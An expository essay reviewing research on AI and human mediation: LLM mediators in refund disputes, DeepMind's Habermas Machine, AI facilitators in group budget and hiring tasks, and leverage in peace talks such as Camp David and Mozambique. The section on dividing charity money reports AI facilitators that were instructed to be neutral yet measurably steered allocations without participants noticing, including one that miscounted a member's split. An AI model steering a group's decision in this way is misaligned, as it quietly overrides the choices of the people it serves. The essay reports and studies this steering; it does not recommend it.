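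The points also don't account for pride. The parties earn points for receiving an apology and lose none for giving one, so under this scoring both should always apologise. In one of the disputes with a human mediator, the seller agreed to a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, took down the review and apologised. The buyer refused to apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake, and the talks failed.

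Sellers who ended without a deal received no bonus, so almost any agreement would have paid them more. About half the disputes still ended in impasse. This suggests that difficulty finding a trade was often not the main obstacle to agreement, which may be why an AI that suggested many trades had no clear effect on the impasse rate.

### Why good messages are not enough

Some of the most favourable results for AI mediators come from raters who were not in the dispute. Tan and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes and had both people and GPT-4o choose a type of intervention and write a message. Other people, who did not know which responses were the model's, rated its choice of intervention as equal to or better than the human choice in 62% of cases, and its messages as equal or better in 84%.

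Neither the writers nor the raters had training in mediation, and none were native speakers of English, which may have made the model's fluency more impressive. No disputant replied to the messages, so the ratings can't show whether the messages would have settled a dispute.

The raters also disliked some behaviour that might have helped. People often proposed very specific solutions or said who was at fault, and the raters scored those messages lower. In one dispute, someone wanted a friend to delete an embarrassing photograph. The human writer said the friend must delete it because keeping it online was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both of them found funny, and the rater preferred GPT-4o's message. It is more tactful, but it might be useless to someone who just wants the photograph gone.

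Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, also found that readers preferred a model's interventions to those of untrained people, by 71 to 35. They then studied 98 disputes over the same jersey, in which people played the buyer, the seller and the mediator. Afterwards, the researchers asked GPT-4o when it would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the human mediator's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half.

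This doesn't necessarily mean that the model's timing is good. In a calm dispute, neither the human mediator nor the model has reason to step in. The researchers' measure counts that as perfect agreement, and calm disputes are also more likely to settle. Among mediators who did step in, those who did so for the same reasons as the model had significantly fewer impasses, which is harder to attribute to calm disputes. However, the disputants never spoke to the model.

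Simulations let researchers study many more disputes. In ProMediate and AgentMediation, language models play the disputants too, so researchers can change one feature at a time without recruiting anyone or intruding on private quarrels. The results are useful only to the extent that the models behave like real disputants, and the jersey disputes give some reason to doubt that they do. About one in five of those disputes ended in impasse when people played both sides, with or without a novice mediator, but more than half did when GPT-4o played the buyer. Some of that increase was intentional, because Hale and Gratch wanted difficult disputes. But if replacing one person can change the impasse rate so much, the rate from a simulation with no people in it is weak evidence of how often real customers would settle.

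A simulated disputant may also be too easily persuaded by a mediator that reasons and writes the way it does. Simulations are probably more useful for finding a mediator's faults, such as proposing a trade that plainly hurts one side, than for estimating how many disputes the mediator would settle.

### More trades, and less sense of ownership

The jersey experiment and the research on human mediators together suggest that an AI that readily offers terms will find more trades than one that only asks questions, but that people may be less attached to the result. Both predictions are inferences. The jersey experiment compared AI with novices, not an AI that offers terms with one that only asks questions. The evidence about attachment comes from human mediators, whose opinions and legal advice may have caused more resentment than their proposals did.

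The main risk of proposing terms seems to be that people end up less satisfied. In Maryland, people whose mediators had made more suggestions were less happy months later, but they were not measurably more likely to return to court. This is somewhat reassuring for a company handling refunds, where the parties may never deal with each other again. It is less so for separated parents, who will have to keep adjusting their agreement and may need to learn how to do it without a mediator.

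Designers can also change how readily an AI offers terms. In Tan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o most often chose to help the parties understand each other's views. The newer model in the jersey experiment constantly suggested trade-offs. It had access to both sides' priorities and instructions to look for mutually beneficial deals.

A designer could therefore have the system ask both parties for ideas first and make its own proposals only if they get stuck. It could then offer two or three packages and invite the parties to alter them. This would also make the parties less likely to fixate on a single figure from the AI, a problem the mediator Lina described. This process would take longer, though, and an angry customer who has already said she wants her money back may not want to answer a chatbot's questions about what she would consider fair.

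## Running a group discussion with an AI facilitator

Members of a residents' association could use a third party's help even when they aren't suing each other. They may want to send the council a shared statement about parking, divide the money left at the end of the year between a bicycle shed and the garden, or hire the most reliable of three builders when each resident has heard different things about them.

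| What the group needs | What gets in the way | What a third party can do | Signs that it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared statement | Members hold different views and word them differently | Draft a text and revise it after criticism | Members endorse the text, including those in the minority |
| A decision | Members want different things | Keep the discussion moving and look for compromises | Members agree, and the third party has not pushed them towards one option |
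| A better-informed judgement | Each member knows something the others don't | Get the facts into the open | The group chooses correctly |

Drafting the statement is formulation, while dividing the money and hiring the builder mostly call for facilitation. The number of settlements is a reasonable measure of success in refund disputes, because an impasse usually leaves both sides worse off. Agreement is a poorer measure in a group discussion like this one, because the residents could all quickly agree on the wrong builder.

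### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that people with opposing views would endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes it as a caucus mediator, because participants communicate only with the machine.

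A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person takes five minutes to write an opinion of up to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate statements that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows the group the statements that do best.
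5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements in response, and the participants vote again.

The voting rule matters because many drafts may be nearly identical. Suppose three of five people want to lower the voting age and two don't, and the model drafts three similar statements in favour and one against. If each person voted only for a favourite, the three supporters might each pick a different statement, and the one against would win with two votes. The machine uses full rankings instead, so each statement in favour beats the one against by three to two, and one of those three wins.

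Choosing a rule also means choosing whom to satisfy. Suppose four people would score a statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth would score it 1, while all five would give a milder statement 5. The first statement wins by 29 to 25 if the scores are added up, but the milder one wins by 5 to 1 if only the lowest score counts. If people rank the statements instead, the first wins again, because four of the five prefer it. DeepMind researchers tried both scoring rules in a predecessor of the machine. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that scoring may reward people who exaggerate their dislike of an option, and that organisers could adjust the voting rule to give minorities more weight.

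The researchers removed parts of the machine and found that the simulated vote contributed most to the statements' popularity. But that vote is only as fair as the model's predictions, so if the model misreads people who write in non-standard English, the simulated vote will misrepresent their preferences. Participants can partly correct this because they vote on the machine's shortlist themselves, but they never see the drafts it discarded.

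### What participants thought of the statements

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues reported experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the AI with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member from each to be the mediator. These mediators received instructions on writing group statements and a generous bonus for every statement that the group liked best. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

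That is a modest advantage over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Its ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

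The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might like a text more just because they worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the revisions. Participants ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher than those that didn't.

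### Whether groups became less divided

Before and after the discussions, participants also said whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured agreement in a group as the gap between the two sides in percentage points. A five-person group that moves from a 3–2 split (60% to 40%) to 4–1 (80% to 20%) therefore rises from 20 to 60.

This score rose after people used the machine but not after they exchanged opinions without a mediator. It usually rises because someone in the minority changes position, and support for the majority position did grow. The score would rise by the same amount whether a dissenter was persuaded by a good argument or just gave in. It is somewhat reassuring that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

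To study the treatment of minorities, the researchers estimated how much each opinion had influenced the statements, using a model that represents the meaning of a text as numbers. The first drafts gave the majority and minority weight in proportion to their size. After the critiques, the statements gave the minority more than its proportional share. This may be because people who already like a statement have less to criticise. The group's opinions nevertheless moved towards the majority. Dissenters may find a position easier to accept once it mentions their objections.

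The team repeated the experiment as a virtual citizens' assembly, with participants who matched the UK population demographically. On controversial issues, separate groups tended to move in the same direction. They might all have found the same arguments convincing, or the machine might have had a slant. The researchers found no relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's views, which makes a slant less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

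### Whether deliberation should aim for agreement

Several critics think the machine was designed for the wrong goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces. According to Zaghouani's (2026) summary of this argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to end in consensus. Deliberation requires people to reason with each other and make up their own minds, and a system that searches for the most popular wording may do part of that for them.

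*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) similarly objects that the design gives people a secondary role and narrows what counts as political. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers built the machine to bring people together and then counted convergence as success, so their results can't show whether convergence was desirable.

Suppose some residents want to ban cars from the courtyard because children play there, while others can't walk far and need to park by the door. Everyone might agree with "We value both safety and access", but that leaves open whether to ban cars, which is the only question the association has to decide.

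Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that a machine optimised for endorsement might write short, bland statements for large groups. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a trade-off on a platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. They compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, and none was best at both reflecting the agents' views and giving a policymaker something to act on. The test covered only ten discussions and used language models as judges.

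The 2026 paper also offers a reply to the critics, although it was first presented before Volpe's article appeared. The paper uses "common ground" to mean whatever people accept for the purpose of a discussion, which can include an account of where they differ. The residents could say, "We agree that children must be safe in the courtyard, but disagree about whether this requires a ban on cars." That would give them an agenda for their next meeting. The paper also stresses that the machine's statements are proposals that people are free to reject.

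This is a good answer to the claim that seeking common ground must hide disagreement. It is a less convincing defence of the machine they tested, which selects statements by predicted popularity. That machine will select a statement that names a disagreement only if it predicts that people will rank it above one that doesn't.

Organisers could instead require drafts to record disagreement. Zaghouani proposes that every draft include a line on unresolved conflicts and that participants be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them, but has not tested the idea. Pol.is, an older online platform, asks people to vote on many short statements and maps which groups disagree about what, rather than looking for a single statement.

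How much a vague statement matters depends on how it will be used. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between public processes that only inform an authority, those whose decisions the authority must carry out unless it formally vetoes them, and those whose decisions are binding. If the residents' statement only informs the council, vagueness wastes an opportunity. If the statement is binding, somebody will later have to decide what "access" means, and the residents may have no say.

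The DeepMind researchers hope to use the machine with far larger groups. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. How people are seated could affect the result. For example, 300 people who share a minority view would be outnumbered at every table if three of them sat at each, but they would produce 30 of the 100 statements if they filled 30 tables of their own.

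The researchers also acknowledge that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, and that nobody knows how much this affects whether they later stand by a joint proposal. It may matter little in a national consultation but more among neighbours who have to share a courtyard. In the Maryland courts, cases with more time in private meetings returned to court more often.

### Dividing real money with an AI in the chat

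*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in live conversations, whereas the Habermas Machine drafts texts for people who don't talk to each other. The study's 879 participants, in groups of three, helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, chatted for up to five minutes, then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went.

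In the first experiment, 204 people tried three AI models that had only brief instructions to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second, 675 people had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion, and the other stepped in when it found specific problems, such as a silent member or a group that agreed without giving reasons.

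Agreement scores in the table below run from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means all three members chose the same split, and 25 means they agreed no more than they would by chance.

| Second experiment, averages per round | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after the discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
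| Words written by the three members together | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in members' number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Members' rating of "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. They had little room to do so, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator already ended in complete agreement.

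Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. Many explained that it had made sure everyone was heard, yet participants didn't contribute more equally or rate themselves as more heard when asked after each round. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". But the number of messages is a crude measure of inclusion, because a quiet member whose only suggestion ends up in the final decision has been included.

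An AI can influence how equally people participate. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates*, a study in Afghanistan, found that women contributed more when software agents took part in the discussion. A five-minute discussion may be too short for a facilitator to notice that someone is silent, invite her to speak and wait for her answer.

### How a summary can move the money

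A high agreement score doesn't show whether the facilitator influenced the choice. Suppose three people would give a charity 10%, 20% and 30% of the money, respectively. If they settle on 20%, they agree completely. They also agree completely if the facilitator keeps repeating the 10% proposal and they settle on that, but the charity gets half as much.

Parisi and colleagues therefore also compared the final allocations. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. On a budget of $1,000, 5.5 points is $55. This is steering, which means that the mediator measurably shifts the decision, whether or not anyone intends it.

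The analysis was exploratory, and nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons. But if the facilitators had no effect, a result this strong (p < 0.001) would appear in at least one of the 18 comparisons only about 2% of the time. A follow-up should measure how far members move during the discussion and treat each group as a single case, because its members influence each other.

Both facilitators had instructions to be neutral and not to introduce ideas, and the summarising one also had instructions not to suggest figures. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that the facilitators often repeated members' proposals, including extreme ones, which made those figures more prominent and perhaps more respectable.

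A transcript from the first experiment shows how this can happen. A group was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had chosen 40/40/20. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but was happy to change. The facilitator repeated both splits, and seconds later the first member offered to raise the animal charities to 50 each. The facilitator then put 50/50/0 to the group, asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a symbolic amount for the orphans, and got each member to confirm. All three liked animals best and might have settled on 50/50/0 anyway, but a split that one member had been happy to change had become the one the others had to accept or oppose.

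A facilitator can also steer a group through its arithmetic. In another discussion, the facilitator, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, kept proposing the average of the members' splits. One member wrote "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the facilitator still counted that member's rainforest share as 40. Its last proposal gave the rainforest charity 21% instead of about 14%, and time ran out before anyone could object.

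Participants evidently didn't feel that the facilitators were pushing them around. Parisi and colleagues write that people reported more trust in the process in the conditions where facilitators influenced the outcome. Their published questionnaire has no question about trust, so there is firmer evidence that people preferred those conditions. Either way, a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the steering. Whether such steering amounts to manipulation is a separate question.

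A facilitator that doesn't take part in the discussion may have less influence on the outcome. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a political conversation an assistant that suggested how to word messages, and the person could edit or ignore the suggestions. The other person found the conversation better, and the participants' policy positions didn't change. In a budget discussion, an organiser could collect each person's preferred split privately and show all the splits at once, so that the facilitator wouldn't choose which figures to repeat.

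### When each member holds part of the answer

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study how groups pool information. Each member gets some facts the others don't have, and the group can find the best option only by combining them. Groups often fail because they spend their time discussing what everybody already knows.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose one of three candidates for a university post, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Every member saw the same four ratings for each candidate, plus two that nobody else had.

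| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1, including private facts | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2, including private facts | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3, including private facts | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The three members combined | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, and A is the right answer. The second member needs the most new information to reach it. She sees one exceptional rating for A and three for B, so she must hear about all three of A's other strengths before A overtakes B.

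A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, an AI facilitator wrote to the whole group, and in the rest, it wrote to each member privately. Whenever somebody posted a message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarising the facts so far, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for a rival candidate because the group was agreeing too quickly. The model wrote the highest-scoring response if its score was above 70.

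Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose A. With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, which makes the odds of a unanimous choice of A 2.7 times as high as without one. The improvement is statistically significant, but with so few groups, the true effect could be much smaller or larger (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28).

The facilitator didn't know the ratings or the right answer. But its instructions listed the topics on which members held private information, which a facilitator in a real meeting may not know. The version that addressed the whole group could therefore direct questions about teaching or funding to the right member.

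A group decided correctly only if all three members voted for A, so a facilitator could help by spreading the facts or by getting members to agree on A. The researchers used the transcripts to work out how many members had seen enough by the end to know that A was best. Regrouping their figures helps separate the two effects.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
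| Groups in which at least two members had seen enough | 18 of 46 | 13 of 46 | 23 of 46 |
| Correct decisions in those groups | 9 of 18 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Correct decisions in the other groups | 6 of 28 (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |

The facilitator that wrote to the whole group seems to have spread the facts more widely. The private one did not, but its groups chose correctly much more often with the facts they had. Part of the explanation may be that facilitated groups were more often unanimous, since a split group is never right but even a unanimous random pick is right one time in three. These figures come from small subgroups, so they are only tentative evidence of how the facilitators helped.

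Participants preferred the shared facilitator to the private one. Some who received private messages disliked that the AI was telling each member something different. Platforms that rely on separate conversations may face the same objection, even when they have no secrets to protect.

### Why the facilitators had different effects

The simplest explanation is that the hiring groups lacked facts, while the charity groups disagreed about values. Everyone in a charity group had the same information, and no additional fact would have settled whether animals matter more than orphans. In the hiring task, all the members wanted the best candidate and would earn a bonus for choosing correctly.

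That can't be the whole explanation, because the Habermas Machine brought people closer together on questions of value such as the voting age. It did so by proposing statements, whereas the charity facilitators were instructed in ways that discouraged proposals. Research on human mediators also suggests that proposals help, since offering terms often increased settlement. The comparison groups also differed. In the Habermas experiments, people without a mediator only exchanged written opinions, and their views didn't converge. Charity groups without a facilitator could talk freely, and that alone raised their agreement from about 52 to 81. An AI may add less when people can already talk to each other.

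Time probably also mattered. The charity discussions stopped after five minutes, while the hiring groups had to talk for at least five and typically took nearly eight. In the first charity experiment, Gemini wrote 539 words per round and the three members together wrote 116. Reading 539 words takes about two of the five minutes.

The problem-spotting facilitator and the one in the hiring task had different results, though both were instructed to look out for silent members and hasty agreement. When a charity group agreed too quickly, the problem-spotting facilitator mostly asked whether everyone really agreed, and it is easy to answer yes. In the hiring task, the AI named a rival candidate and gave reasons for choosing that person, so members had an argument to respond to.

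Facilitation doesn't always work, even in hidden-profile tasks. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, in which an AI facilitator got groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. To find out which differences matter, researchers could test the same facilitator in charity groups whose members have private facts, such as how each charity spends its money, and in charity groups whose members don't.

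### What research on human facilitators would predict

The hiring result fits research on human mediators, which suggests that facilitation should help most when the obstacle is poor communication. Most of the groups didn't pool their facts on their own, though they could have. But they had no reason to bluff, and a facilitator can't expect the same frankness from a tenant and a landlord, who may have something to gain by withholding what they know.

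Parisi and colleagues point to research showing that some people dominate even discussions designed to be fair, so their AI may have failed at something that human facilitators also find difficult. In 2023, Gelauff and colleagues found that participants rated discussions on Stanford University's automated platform as highly as those with human moderators on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Like the preferences in the charity experiments, these ratings don't show that participation was more equal, because people can value a discussion even when it wasn't.

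None of the three main experiments compared AI with professional facilitators, so it is unknown whether AI steers groups more than a person would. A human chair who sums up a meeting can also give one proposal too much attention. But chairs have different leanings, which may partly cancel out over many meetings. A single model used in all of those meetings could push every group the same way. In a $1 million city budget, a consistent shift of 5.5 percentage points would move $55,000.

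## Using leverage: rewards, threats and guarantees

A mediator who asks questions, passes on messages or proposes terms can change only what the parties know and think. A directive mediator can also use leverage to change what they gain or lose by agreeing. Research on wars and international crises suggests that leverage gets more agreements signed, but that some of them fail once the mediator's attention moves elsewhere.

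### Kinds of leverage

Rewards and penalties are the most obvious kinds of leverage. Crescenzi and colleagues describe an American envoy who went to mediate between St Domingo and Haiti in the early 1850s with instructions on when to threaten Haiti with a French and British blockade. A mediator can also guarantee an agreement by promising to protect or compensate a party if the other side breaks it after signing.

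A mediator can also control the agenda or set a deadline. Announcing that the talks will end on Friday makes it riskier to hold out for a better offer, if the parties believe the announcement.

Some mediators have little except the parties' trust. Reid (2017), in *Finding a Peace that Lasts*, calls this "credibility leverage", as distinct from the "capability leverage" that comes from money and power. Reid traces credibility to historical and cultural ties that help a mediator understand the conflict. Calling it leverage stretches the word's usual meaning, since a trusted mediator with no money can do little to penalize a party for refusing, beyond embarrassing it.

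| Kind of leverage | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Aid for a government that signs | Until the money runs out |
| Penalty | Sanctions on a government that refuses | As long as the mediator is willing to impose it |
| Guarantee | Peacekeepers between two armies | Until they leave |
| Agenda or deadline | Talks that end on Friday | Until the parties sign |
| Trust | A bishop whom both sides know | Possibly long after the talks |

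### How a deal can come to depend on the mediator

Two governments are fighting over a territory that yields 100 a year. Each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and puts the cost of fighting at 5 a year. Fighting therefore looks worth 60 − 5 = 55 to each of them. Since 55 + 55 is more than 100, no division satisfies both. (Their chances can't really add up to 120%, so at least one of them is too optimistic.)

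A mediator now offers 15 a year for as long as peace lasts. That makes 115 to share, and an equal split gives each side 57.5, so both sign. If the mediator later loses interest and stops paying, each side is left with 50, which is less than the 55 it expects from fighting.

A threat could replace the payments. If the mediator would impose a penalty of 6 a year on whichever side attacked, attacking would be worth only 49, and both would keep to an equal split. The mediator spends nothing unless one side attacks. But the threat has to last as long as the payments would have, and each government has to accept less than it thinks it could win.

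The payments can also keep the peace until the parties no longer need them. If both governments realize that their chances are even, fighting is worth only 45 to each and the equal split holds without help. It also holds if peace brings investment that raises the territory's yield to 112, because each half is then worth 56. Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, similarly describes economic development after a war as a way to give more groups their own reason to keep the peace.

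Pressure can do lasting damage if it produces the wrong terms. Suppose the battles have shown both governments that one of them has a 70% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 65 to the stronger side and 25 to the weaker, so any division that gives the stronger side between 65 and 75 can hold without outside pressure. A mediator in a hurry might impose 50–50 because it looks fair, but the stronger side would then have a reason to attack as soon as the pressure eased.

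Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found this pattern in real ceasefires. Ceasefires brought about by third-party pressure, which they call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires were more likely to last after wars in which one side had consistently won the battles, presumably because both sides could tell what terms the fighting justified. Werner and Yuen conclude that getting the terms right may matter more than any rewards or penalties written into the agreement.

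### Camp David, 1978

By 1978 Egypt and Israel had fought five wars, and Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula for eleven years. That September, President Jimmy Carter brought the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, for 13 days. The two leaders got on so badly that Carter's team soon kept them apart. Because the team carried drafts between them, much of its work was formulation.

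The United States used its power to help with problems that drafting could not solve. Israel did not want to lose its military airfields in Sinai, so the United States offered to help build new ones inside Israel. When Sadat prepared to leave the talks, Carter warned him that leaving would damage Egypt's relations with the United States. After Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, the United States provided nearly $5 billion in extra loans and grants, about $3 billion of it for Israel. American troops later joined the international force that monitors Sinai.

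The treaty has lasted, but American military aid to both countries also continued for decades. Camp David is therefore good evidence that a deal can survive while a mediator keeps paying for it, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the aid ends. The leaders also signed a second framework, on Palestinian self-government in the West Bank and Gaza, which achieved very little. No comparable money or guarantees supported it, but the Palestinians had also taken no part in the talks, which may explain the failure just as well.

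Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, warns against giving Carter too much credit. After five wars, both countries knew how much harm fighting did. Sadat had already risked his standing at home and with his Arab allies by visiting Jerusalem in 1977. Neither leader wanted to attend such a public meeting unless success was possible, and both had much to lose if a complete failure alienated the United States.

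If Sadat and Begin came to Camp David partly because they needed American support, Carter's leverage was affecting them before the talks began, which makes the effect of his mediation hard to separate from the conditions that made it promising.

### Mozambique, 1990 to 1992

The talks that ended Mozambique's civil war took place at the Rome headquarters of the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay association. The community had no troops and little money, but it had sent aid to Mozambique, knew people in the Frelimo government, and could reach the Renamo rebels through Jaime Gonçalves, a Mozambican archbishop. Two of its members mediated alongside Gonçalves and Mario Raffaelli, an Italian politician.

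The talks began in July 1990 with a joint statement in which the two sides promised to look for common ground before turning to their differences. They then agreed on one subject at a time, such as political parties, elections and a new army, and left the general ceasefire until the end. The mediators could not push the parties and had to wait for them, so the talks took 27 months, and the war went on in the meantime.

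Much of the leverage that Sant'Egidio lacked came from elsewhere. Renamo had lost most of its backing from South Africa, and a severe drought made it harder for both sides to keep fighting. Italy and other governments supported the talks, and a United Nations fund of more than $15 million helped Renamo become a political party. After the parties signed a peace agreement in October 1992, the UN sent several thousand peacekeepers, who stayed until after the 1994 elections. Renamo lost and accepted the result, though some of its fighters took up arms again in 2013.

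People who want mediation without pressure often use Mozambique as a model, and the case suggests that trust can bring enemies together and keep them talking. But outsiders paid for and policed the agreement, as they did in Sinai. The main difference is that the United States mediated the Egyptian-Israeli deal and was also its main source of money, while Sant'Egidio, the mediator in Mozambique, left the paying and policing to others.

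The peace process in Aceh, an Indonesian province with a separatist rebellion, involved less outside leverage. Beardsley's 2013 essay describes how Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, helped the two sides reach an agreement though he had no power to reward or punish them. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the Indonesian army's recent gains had already made both sides more willing to settle. In Beardsley's view, mediators without leverage can do very well with parties who want peace, but struggle to make unwilling parties want it.

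### What happens to agreements over time

Statistics on many conflicts show a similar trade-off. In the crises that Beardsley and colleagues studied, directive mediation did most to produce formal agreements, while facilitation did most to reduce tension permanently. *Agreement without peace* (Beardsley 2008) compared mediated agreements with those the parties reached alone, using crises from the same period, 1918 to 2001. Mediation made it easier to settle, but mediated agreements were less durable in the long run. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarise the pattern by saying that after mediation, the risk of renewed conflict is lower for the first few years and higher afterwards.

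In *The mediation dilemma*, Beardsley uses two datasets and several historical cases to argue that parties may formally agree to concessions they can't sustain, then return to conflict when the mediator's influence fades. The benefit of mediation seems to last about four and a half years.

Reid studied mediation attempts in civil wars between 1989 and 2006 and found that mediators with money and power were more likely to achieve a short-term success, while those with credibility produced more durable settlements. Agreements reached with credibility leverage lasted more than twice as long as those reached without it, according to Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*. A mediator can have both kinds of leverage, so the finding supports the value of credibility without showing that money does harm.

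Two researchers, Ruhe and Volg, later reanalysed Beardsley's evidence and disagreed about how to describe it. Beardsley had looked at how the risk of failure changes over time. Ruhe and Volg looked at the share of agreements that survive. An invented example shows how the two measures can leave different impressions:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of failing that year, with pressure from a mediator | 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
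| Risk of failing that year, without a mediator | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Share still intact, with pressure from a mediator | 95% | 90% | 77% | 65% | 55% |
| Share still intact, without a mediator | 80% | 68% | 61% | 58% | 55% |

From the third year, agreements made under pressure are more likely to fail than those made without it. But a larger share of them are still holding until the fifth year, and by then they have provided more years of peace. A rising risk of failure is a sign that the pressure is wearing off, but it doesn't prove that using pressure was a mistake.

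*Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, a reply to Ruhe and Volg, accepts that survival rates make the choice facing policymakers clearer and that gentle mediation did less for lasting peace than the original analysis suggested. But it maintains that changes in risk are needed to test the theory, and that almost all of Beardsley's original conclusions still hold. The evidence that pressure does harm later is therefore stronger than the evidence that gentle mediation has a lasting benefit.

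### Whether leverage is to blame

Mediators with leverage may have less durable agreements because they settle harder conflicts. For example, if 20 of 100 conflicts are ready for peace, a mediator without leverage might settle only those 20, with 16 of the agreements lasting. A mediator with leverage might settle the same 20 equally well and push through agreements in another 40, with 10 of those lasting. Only 43% of the second mediator's agreements would last (26 of 60), compared with 80% of the first's, but the second would have produced ten more lasting agreements.

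Reid's comparison could partly reflect this. If trusted mediators reach agreements mainly where the parties are already willing, as in Aceh, those agreements would last longer even if trust contributed nothing. Beardsley's 2006 research, which tried to correct for which mediators end up in which conflicts, is also more favorable to leverage. It found that mediation worked best when the most resourceful mediators were willing to use every tactic they had, as long as the parties were not just stalling.

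Whether the ten extra successes are worth having depends on what happens in the 30 places where the imposed agreement fails. In Rwanda, strong outside pressure and the promise of a peacekeeping force produced the Arusha Accords of 1993. The peacekeepers arrived late and in smaller numbers than expected, and the accords left out extremist Hutu groups, whose militias carried out the genocide of 1994. Beardsley notes that the civil war before the accords had been far less dangerous to civilians. He contrasts Rwanda with Bosnia, where NATO bombing and American pressure in 1995 stopped a humanitarian disaster, although the peace remained fragile. As a rule of thumb, he would reserve heavy pressure for stopping mass killing that is under way or about to start.

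Rwanda also suggests that the problem may be removing leverage too soon. Between 1940 and 1992, only about a third of negotiations to end civil wars led to a peace agreement that the parties carried out, but negotiations almost always succeeded when a third party helped enforce or verify the agreement. Some of this difference may also be due to selection, since governments prefer to guarantee agreements that look likely to hold.

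Research on wars between states is more divided. An earlier study found that demilitarised zones, outside guarantees and peacekeepers made peace last longer. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) extended that study's data to ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect. Peace lasted longer mainly when the victor had replaced the loser's government. A mediator can't offer a change of government, and few countries will pay for peacekeepers indefinitely.

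### Talks that only buy time

Leverage can also bring parties to talks when they don't want an agreement. A government facing sanctions may attend only to please its donors, and a losing army may attend only to get a few weeks' pause in the fighting so it can bring up reinforcements.

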